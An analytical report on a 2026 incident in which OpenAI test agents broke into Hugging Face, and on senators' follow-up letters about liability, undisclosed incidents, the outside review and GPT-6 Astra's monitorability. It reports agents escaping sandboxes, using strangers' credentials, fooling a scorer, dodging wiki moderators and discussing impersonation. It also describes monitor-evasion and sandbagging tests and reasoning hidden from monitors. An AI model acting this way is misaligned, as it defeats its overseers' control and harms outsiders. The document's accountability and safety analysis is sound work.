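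Product liability fits this breach poorly, mainly because it traditionally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product. OpenAI never sold IM1, which did most of the attacking. It did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the test version that took part. Courts have also long disagreed about whether software is a product, although some have begun to treat it as one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims against a chatbot's maker over the death of her teenage son.

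### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley had been trying to change liability law since at least May 2023, when he proposed a federal right for people harmed by AI to sue companies. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked at a Senate hearing where Altman was a witness, according to his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*.

In September 2025 he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act (Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development) to do this. The bill would define AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. A plaintiff could win by proving that the developer had not taken reasonable care over the design or warnings, or had broken an express promise about the product. Even if it had taken reasonable care, the developer could be liable if the product was defective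 and unreasonably dangerous. Companies that deploy someone else's system would be liable mainly if they had substantially modified or deliberately misused it. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and private individuals could all sue, and developers could not use their terms of service to avoid liability.

The bill would settle whether software is a product and would count financial loss as harm, both of which would help a company in Hugging Face's position. Whether it would cover IM1 is less clear. Durbin and Hawley presented the bill two weeks after a hearing on chatbots and children, and they mainly had in mind people harmed by products that companies had offered to the public. A court might well hesitate to apply it to a prototype that escaped from a laboratory. The bill had not become law when Hawley wrote to Altman.

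### Computer crime and the missing intent

If a person had done what the agents did, prosecutors would have turned first to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Its central offences require *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation. One of them covers recklessly causing damage, but only if the damage results from intentional, unauthorised access. So even if Hawley proved that OpenAI's managers were reckless in letting the tests run, he would not have shown that they committed this crime.

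The law does not require malice, so OpenAI's early defence slightly missed the point. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the company said its models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. But a student who hacks into a school's computer to find the exam answers still intends to break in. The August evidence also contradicts the article's suggestion that the AI did not know it was hacking, since many agents wrote that they were acting outside their task. If those agents were people, their chains of thought would be excellent evidence for a prosecutor. OpenAI's stronger defence is that the agents are not people and that no human at the company is known to have wanted the break-in.

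The CFAA also lets victims sue, and unlike negligence law, it counts the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion as a loss, with a threshold of only $5,000. But victims must still show that someone violated the act, which again raises the problem of intent. In 2001 Congress also excluded claims for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". It had ordinary software makers in mind, but a developer whose model hacks somebody would certainly try to use the exclusion.

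Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar point at Hawley's hearing. According to Roll Call, he said that lawmakers wrote the intent standard for human perpetrators and that it could limit the use of hacking laws. He saw more promise in civil law, through state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive business practices. States have comparable powers. In a letter of 4 August on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) warned OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Ohm also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable for harm their systems cause even if they were not careless. Under such a rule, OpenAI's liability would not depend on who at the company had understood the message board.

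*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill that would rewrite the hacking law to make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill's terms. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

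*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for "strict developer liability". If that means liability without fault, the bill is milder than the description, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. But the bill attaches criminal penalties to a test for developers that is much closer to negligence than to recklessness, and Murphy said that executives could go to jail. Such penalties are unusual, because people in the United States rarely go to prison for carelessness unless somebody has died or been badly hurt.

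The test would have been awkward for OpenAI. The company was running ExploitGym to find out how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might be able to. Prosecutors would not need to prove that a manager had understood the late May warning, and the case would depend on whether the sandbox and the July repair were reasonable. But even if Congress passed Hawley's bill, prosecutors could not apply it to the July breach, because the Constitution forbids Congress to make past conduct a crime. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a purely civil approach with her CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Hugging Face was such a third party.

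## Blumenthal's letter: undisclosed incidents and the limits of the outside review

Blumenthal suspected that the public had heard only part of what OpenAI's agents had done. Five of his seven questions concern incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed, the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, and the committee that oversees safety at the company. The other two are about GPT-6 Astra.

Blumenthal (2026) hedged only some of his charges. He stated as fact that the agents had coordinated to avoid detection and broken into other companies, and that researchers had found nearly 20,000 agent posts on an abandoned German website. He wrote only that OpenAI "may have limited" the outside review, and that agents "may have attempted" to impersonate the German site's administrators. He was less cautious about the review later in the letter, where he referred to reports of OpenAI "taking steps to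 limit independent accountability". The accompanying press release, Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026), accused the company outright of dictating the review's terms.

The statement about avoiding detection is true but easy to misread. The agents in the July breach were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that they were trying to fool a human. The evidence of agents hiding from people comes from the German site.

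### Earlier escapes

Question 1 asks for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents "escaped containment and engaged in unauthorized activities". It is based on a remark by an anonymous OpenAI employee. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), published in Time on 24 July, quotes the employee as saying that to outsiders the breach felt like a warning shot, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee added that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that OpenAI always tried to patch the holes but could not patch them all.

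The remark is thin evidence on its own, since it comes from one unnamed person who gives no dates and no count, but other sources support it. Booth notes that on 20 July, the day before OpenAI took responsibility for the breach, the company disclosed that it had shut down another internal deployment after the model escaped its sandbox. Several OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

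The question covers only incidents that involve both an escape and unauthorised activity, so OpenAI could leave out a good deal. In its August report, OpenAI describes an agent that used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May to look for a file. That agent had permission to be on the internet, so arguably it had not escaped. OpenAI could say much the same about the agents on the German site.

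House members had already asked more broadly how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, but OpenAI gave no number. In the House Democrats' follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar complained that OpenAI's reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but did not describe them or say how many there were.

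### The German wiki

The German website is DseWiki, a wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers led by Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, found the agents' posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity. They published their report on 4 September, five days before Blumenthal wrote his letter.

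These agents were working on a different task from those that attacked Hugging Face. They were answering timed research questions using the web. OpenAI apparently meant them only to read pages, but the wiki's old software let them write to it too. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the main dates. Agents started posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned some up on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, as agents left each other answers to save time. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names starting "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July.

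Blumenthal's figure of nearly 20,000 posts is a little high, though the difference doesn't affect his argument. Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* for Reuters. SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 posts, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 different names.

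Blumenthal's description of the posts as coming from agents "identifying themselves as OpenAI" is looser, because only about half the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Such names prove little, since anyone can type one. The researchers also relied on server logs that traced much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. By the time Blumenthal wrote, OpenAI had confirmed its role, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports.

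Blumenthal was right to be cautious about impersonation. Ars Technica describes posts about possible ways to impersonate moderators, which is evidence of planning. His claim that agents used anonymity tools goes a little beyond the Reuters account, in which agents discussed using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Reuters did report efforts to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considered them a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disagreed.

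### When OpenAI found out

Blumenthal asked in question 2 how OpenAI had failed to notice the posts for several weeks, but in question 6 he cited the researchers' suggestion that the company knew by June. Both could be true, because the posting began in May. He asked when OpenAI learned that its agents might have used other sites, and why it had not disclosed this.

The evidence that OpenAI found out in June is circumstantial. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that the posting stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. But Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode, which would show only that the company found out eventually. The agents' run may have ended on its own. Two people familiar with the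 matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki "weeks ago" and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Their account points to late July or August.

The date also matters for Hawley's charge of recklessness. If staff knew by 22 June that agents were taking over a stranger's website, they had reason to worry about harm to outsiders before the 27 June alert, when on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue, and before the tests restarted in July.

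OpenAI gave two reasons for its silence. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that breach. This is reasonable up to a point, but the August report does include a May episode that OpenAI considers unconnected to the breach, in which agents used other people's credentials on Hugging Face. After confirming the incident, OpenAI also said that the industry has no standard for disclosing this kind of misbehaviour, and promised to publish a framework within weeks. It did not say what it had known about the wiki, or when.

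OpenAI had already described the behaviour, but not the site. In its summary of 26 August, it explained that agents often began by leaving a note "in some external system", which others then found and used. It gave a made-up web address in which one agent supplies an answer and asks for another, and called the example highly representative. Only someone who already knew about the wiki could have recognised it from this description.

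Four people told Reuters that attempts inside OpenAI to widen the investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident were false. Willison considers that denial quite narrow, but he doubts there was a cover-up, because anyone could find the posts on the public internet.

No American law required OpenAI to report the wiki. Booth explains that the California and New York laws on AI incidents apply only when an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or damage property worth over $1 billion. The European Union's AI Act has a broader duty to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. The Next Web doubts that the case fits the EU's reporting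 categories, which cover security breaches and serious harm. Even so, OpenAI had told the Commission about an incident that House members had asked about in August without getting an answer.

### The other websites

Blumenthal cites a thread on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, for his claim that agents had abused "still more websites". Better evidence appeared the same day. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports, among other finds, that agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. They had also exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa.

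Some agents had searched the web for exposed API keys (passcodes that let software use an online service) and used them to get data from an FBI crime statistics site. The researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database. The data was public, and the keys only got the agents past limits meant to stop bots. Still, the attack on Hugging Face also began with the use of strangers' credentials to finish a task. Agents also loaded one page on Vanderbilt University's site tens of thousands of times, which wrote someone's key into a public log.

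Outside groups counted different numbers of sites. By 10 September the Nightingale researchers had added ten sites to their report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The volunteer group Swarmchasers listed at least 14. Most of the volunteers' finds were a handful of posts, much of their list lacked independent confirmation, and nobody had yet traced most of the new sites to any company. An answer to Blumenthal's question 2 would have helped here, since OpenAI could check its own records while outsiders had to guess from the agents' odd names and repeated phrases.

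At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. TechSpot reports that OpenAI told Reuters its broader review had found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. That is consistent with the researchers' findings, most of which were closer to spam than to hacking. But it does not answer Blumenthal's question, because he asked for every site, not just those that had suffered as badly as Hugging Face.

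### How independent the outside review was

In Question 3, Blumenthal asks whether OpenAI restricted what METR and Redwood could see. He calls their work an independent audit, while the reviewers called it a "brief independent investigation". The difference matters because an audit is independent only if someone other than the company sets its scope, the auditors can see the data they think they need, and they can publish their findings without the company's permission.

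OpenAI set the scope of the outside review. Blumenthal reports, citing the New York Times of 3 September, that the company allowed data on only a single week. Fortune (2026) had likewise reported that OpenAI asked for a review of 7 to 13 July. The official review period was longer, from 26 June to 13 July, but Blumenthal's description fits the data, since virtually all the transcripts the reviewers read date from 7 July or later.

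OpenAI gave the reviewers reasons for both dates: agents first gained administrator control of the package server on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Those limits are sensible for a study of that attack, but they exclude the May message boards and the agents' campaign inside OpenAI's network, which went on until 19 July. They also exclude almost all of the German wiki activity, since its busiest period ended four days before the review period began.

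METR and OpenAI narrowed the review further by agreeing on seven questions, including what the agents had been thinking and whether they had hidden their actions. OpenAI asked for the one on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR and OpenAI agreed to leave out whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated. The question about a wider pattern is close to Blumenthal's first two questions.

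The reviewers did much better on data, at least for the week they studied. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, it invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. To check for remaining gaps, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

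The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run IM1, the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it from research use. They could therefore describe what IM1 had done but not test what else it might do. According to The Decoder, METR had written in its own published standard for a thorough investigation that investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar incidents.

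The reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts because they were so long, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had given the change an innocent description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers caught no lies in Sol's analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed any. They discuss this weakness at length, but Blumenthal did not ask about it. Casar had raised the problem of errors in the AI's analysis a week before Blumenthal's letter.

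OpenAI also controlled much of what the reviewers could publish. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. To protect its intellectual property, it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report. It also removed some background on how it had trained and used IM1. The reviewers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

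The reviewers were also under a subtler pressure. They changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and they admit that worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting decisions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, put it more bluntly, telling Nolan that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the pressure is a reason to trust them, but an auditor with a legal right of access would not have had to worry about being invited back.

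Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that a truly independent investigation was impossible on OpenAI's terms, and compared it to a plane crash inquiry after someone had destroyed the wreckage. That goes too far, because OpenAI kept IM1. Rebuilding the package server cleared the first message board, but the August report says the company preserved the old server's storage, so investigators with wider terms might still be able to read what agents wrote on the board in May and June.

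OpenAI can fairly reply that no law required it to invite outside reviewers. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way, and they called the exercise "an excellent precedent". Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI "may" have limited the review, and the reviewers' own account confirms that it did. Their account gives less support to his suggestion that OpenAI refused requests for data. They mention one thing they did not get, the exact time of each action by each agent, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available.

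### The Safety and Security Committee

Question 7 concerns OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Blumenthal describes as a body that makes recommendations to the board. He asks when the committee learned of the breaches, what part it played in the investigation and the outside review, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations.

The committee has more power than he suggests. Fortune (2025) describes it as a four-person panel, led by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Kolter does not sit on the company's own board, but under an agreement with California's attorney general he can attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee's remit covers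 safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Its members include Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021.

In July, OpenAI had partly answered the question about the investigation. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson on 24 July as saying that the company's review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The committee therefore knew about the breach within five days of the 19 July alert. It is unclear what that oversight involved, and OpenAI's summary a month later does not mention the committee.

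The date the committee first heard about the trouble that preceded the breach would be more revealing. Responders knew about the takeover of the package server by 5 July, four days before the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the committee also knew, it could have delayed the release while OpenAI investigated, but if nobody had told it, its power to stop a release was of little use. Blumenthal's question about rejected recommendations would not reveal a failure to inform the committee, which could not have made a recommendation about an incident it had never heard of.

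## Van Hollen's letter: the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra and federal access

Blumenthal's other two questions are about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, less than two months after the breach. Van Hollen's letter is mainly about the same model. Investigators had relied largely on the agents' chains of thought to work out why they had attacked Hugging Face, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less than theirs did.

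### What Van Hollen asked for

In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Van Hollen called on Altman to answer questions about the new model's safety and to "reconcile concerning statements" about OpenAI's continuing development work. The Associated Press story on ABC News confirms that he cited the breach and wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to information for assessing the models.

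According to TMTPost, Van Hollen asked what risk standard OpenAI had applied in approving Astra's release, whether US agencies had evaluated the model, and whether similar incidents had followed the breach and the takeover of the German website. He wanted OpenAI to give technical information to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If OpenAI could not show that Astra was monitorable enough to be safe, he wrote, it should stop offering the model to the public at once. Sina, another Chinese site, carries the same summary and credits it to Jiemian News, so it adds no independent support.

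Most of this fits the Associated Press account. The NSA and CISA both defend government networks, and NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The withdrawal demand needs more caution because the Associated Press does not mention it, even though it would be the most dramatic line in any of the three letters.

OpenAI had already published a partial answer on risk standards. Its Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous ability and requires stronger safeguards at each level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking, and that it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. By the release, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. This means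 that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI has published no comparable threshold for monitorability. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, the company promises not to accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. It does not say what the limit is, so Van Hollen had good reason to ask.

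*OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 25 September, eight days after Van Hollen's deadline, that OpenAI had disclosed agent activity involving three federal bodies. Van Hollen had asked about similar incidents after the breach, so whether this activity counts depends on when it happened. One of those bodies is the Census Bureau, which falls within the remit of Hawley's subcommittee.

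### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, and why, from its reasoning and actions. The overseer is usually another model, because agents produce far more text than people can read.

In OpenAI's main set of tests, Astra does a task, and a monitor (here GPT-5.6 Sol) answers a question about what Astra did. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answer with the correct one, which it has established separately. In some tests, OpenAI adds a hint to the task and asks the monitor whether the hint affected Astra's answer. In others, it chooses a problem with few possible solutions and asks which steps Astra took. It also sets coding tasks where it can check for cheating, and asks whether Astra cheated.

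A useful monitor must catch misconduct without raising constant false alarms. OpenAI's score, called g-mean², therefore combines two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of misconduct cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flagged everything would score 1 × 0 = 0. One that flagged 80 per cent of misconduct cases and cleared 90 per cent of innocent ones would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

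OpenAI runs these tests by giving the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. The live system that monitors customers' use of Astra is given both. A poor result from the chain of thought alone is therefore reason for concern about one source of evidence, but it does not mean that OpenAI cannot see what Astra is doing.

### What the tests found

When Astra was under no pressure to hide anything, monitors that saw only its chain of thought generally did worse than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra writes less and sometimes writes nothing. Most of the gap closes when Astra reasons at length, but not on every test. In one set of health questions, a hint changed Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them.

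Monitors that saw the reasoning and actions together also did worse with Astra. They did better when they saw only the actions, but one test makes this less reassuring. Both models secretly put confidential figures into their work, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them clumsily. OpenAI notes that Astra was no less intent on hiding them.

OpenAI also measured how far Astra can control its chain of thought when told to. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor. Astra alternated capital and small letters on request while working through a physics problem. When told to think about something other than a history question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered the question correctly. Earlier models mostly expressed worry about such instructions and failed to follow them.

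The system card includes tests by two outside groups. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied Astra's reasoning, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, studied its behavior.

| Test | Tested by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about its chain of thought, at 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text) | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
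| Obeys instructions about its chain of thought | UK AI Security Institute | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time with no written reasoning | UK AI Security Institute | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate poor performance that a monitor catches from the chain of thought, when the model has orders to hide it | OpenAI | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Runs with falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

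The fourth row concerns sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the accuracy of both fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the model usually evaded a monitor built to look for sandbagging in its reasoning. The first layer of OpenAI's live monitoring system, which also has access to the models' actions, caught almost none of this sandbagging by either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret. TMTPost lists the validity of safety tests among Van Hollen's concerns, and a model that hid its abilities could look safer in those tests than it was.

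Other results are better for OpenAI. The company ordered Astra to attack a decoy target and, in some runs, told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. In those runs Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none for some successful attacks, but a monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's own systems in a simulation, Astra sometimes kept the live monitoring system from rating the incident urgent enough to page the security team.

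Astra also failed to hide long calculations. OpenAI gave it secret maths problems that took between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve and told it to work on them during a coding job. A monitor with the full record always detected this. OpenAI infers that Astra can conceal misconduct mainly when the misconduct requires little or no written reasoning.

However, that category is growing. The third row of the table shows a roughly ninefold rise in the length of maths problems Astra can handle without writing anything down. The institute warns that the estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data, but OpenAI's own tests also showed a large increase in what Astra can do without written reasoning.

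### What "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" mean

In question 4, Blumenthal addresses a possible cause by asking how OpenAI assessed whether technical changes to Astra, "including 'opaque recurrence' and 'recurrent depth'", would affect oversight and record-keeping.

Most leading language models are transformers, which produce text one token at a time. For each token, a transformer carries out its calculation in a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back when producing later tokens. A written chain of thought therefore works like scrap paper that people can also read.

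Recurrent depth means running a model's internal numbers through some of the same layers several times before producing a token, so the model can do more steps of calculation without writing more text. "Opaque recurrence" is a broader term for designs in which a model feeds the results of earlier calculations back into itself as numbers instead of words. Some of these designs carry the numbers over from one token to the next, so the model can continue a line of reasoning that never appears as text. An investigator could save the numbers but would not know how to interpret most of them.

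Either design would let a model solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, which is what the institute observed. The observation does not prove that Astra uses either one, since better training or a larger model could have a similar effect. Blumenthal treats the changes as established. According to Semafor, reports surfaced on 2 September, the day before the release, that OpenAI might have deliberately made less of the model's thinking visible in order to improve its abilities.

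The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident that architectural changes had not caused the fall in monitorability. In the system card, OpenAI says only that it is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain why Astra has more *control* over its chain of thought. It makes no such claim about Astra's greater ability to work without writing out its reasoning, although it found that the two increases go together.

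OpenAI has some evidence for its narrower claim. Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A model's architecture normally stays the same during that stage, so training must have played a part. But a new architecture could have made the training more effective at producing this ability. To answer Blumenthal properly, OpenAI would have to compare similar models with and without the design changes, or explain why it had not.

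OpenAI normally shows customers a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original, which affects the record-keeping part of Van Hollen's question. When the UK institute ran long simulated cyberattacks through the customer interface, up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing. An outside investigator with only a customer's records might therefore have very little reasoning to examine, even if Astra had written some.

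### Whether OpenAI should have released Astra

In question 5, Blumenthal asks why OpenAI deployed a model that was "more capable of evading accountability" only weeks after the breach. He cites a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and says safety researchers had warned that changes to Astra could make such investigations harder.

The breach is the best argument for that warning. The METR and Redwood reviewers could correct Hugging Face's account of the agents' motive because they had the agents' reasoning. If Astra agents did something similar without writing down their reasons, investigators might never learn why. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the reviewers, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head" and called this "extremely concerning", according to Semafor. The Verge's *Researchers fear safety disaster ahead of OpenAI’s Astra release*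 quoted a warning that Astra might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

OpenAI replies in its *Safety overview* (2026) that preventing misconduct matters more than detecting it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also points out that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially released Astra only to businesses, to give them time to fix vulnerabilities.

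OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to all internal and customer use in which Astra operates software tools. This may be the company's strongest point, since the agents' open admissions in July raised no alarm because the monitor was not running. A monitored model could be safer than an unmonitored one, even if it reveals less.

The outside tests support OpenAI on Astra's conduct, at least on the surface. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to. These results count against Blumenthal's statement that OpenAI's changes had made Astra "more prone to deception". His claim that Astra showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew about a monitor has better support, because it did so in the decoy test. In the main sandbagging test,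 it did so only after OpenAI explicitly told it to avoid detection.

But Astra often recognises that it is being tested. In Apollo's tests it mentioned this in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. Apollo therefore considers the low rate of misconduct weak evidence that Astra is well aligned. In the UK institute's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope, but this would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world if it did so only after correctly working out that the targets were fake.

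This weakens OpenAI's defence, because its case for Astra's alignment depends partly on its ability to monitor Astra. When a model behaves well in a test, reading its reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether it would behave well elsewhere. This is harder when Astra writes out less of its reasoning. On 9 September, the date of Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI revised its system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

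The decision to release Astra looks defensible if the concern is another breach like July's. Breaking into dozens of servers takes many conspicuous actions, and monitors that saw Astra's actions did well at detecting that kind of attack. The decision is harder to defend for quieter misconduct, such as sandbagging or slightly spoiling research, because those actions can look like honest mistakes. OpenAI accepts that distinction in its system card.

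Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, says models may be becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job within a year. OpenAI gives no odds, but says that similar declines in monitorability in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor.

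OpenAI held back a later model that month. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. So OpenAI was applying some standard of conduct to its release decisions, although the reason it gave did not concern monitorability.

### What federal agencies could already see

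Van Hollen's question about US agencies already had a partial answer. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that, shortly before the release, Altman confirmed the Trump administration's voluntary review of Astra and called it a "productive process". The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days under this arrangement, but the administration does not intend to publish its review framework. Altman's remark did not show what the reviewers tested or whether they had any objections.

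The arrangement comes from Executive Order 14409. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Warner and four other Democratic senators had complained about it in August. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked the administration which officials judge a model's risks and what legal powers it would use to restrict one. The agencies they asked about included all three on Van Hollen's reported list.

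Their letter also shows that "voluntary" needs some qualification, because a company in OpenAI's position could reasonably wonder what might happen if it refused a review. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered OpenAI's rival Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the Senate letter, officials cited an undisclosed national security concern, which they later described as a narrow method of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after private negotiations.

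Van Hollen's demand would have given federal agencies further access to Astra after its release, when customers were using it in ways that a short test could not cover. It would also have drawn attention to monitorability at agencies that might otherwise have concentrated on Astra's hacking ability. To assess monitorability, they would probably have needed the original chains of thought, details of the architecture and the records of OpenAI's own monitors. The UK institute, for example, could not complete tests of Astra as an agent in its limited testing time, and it made no claim about whether Astra could evade monitors in practice.

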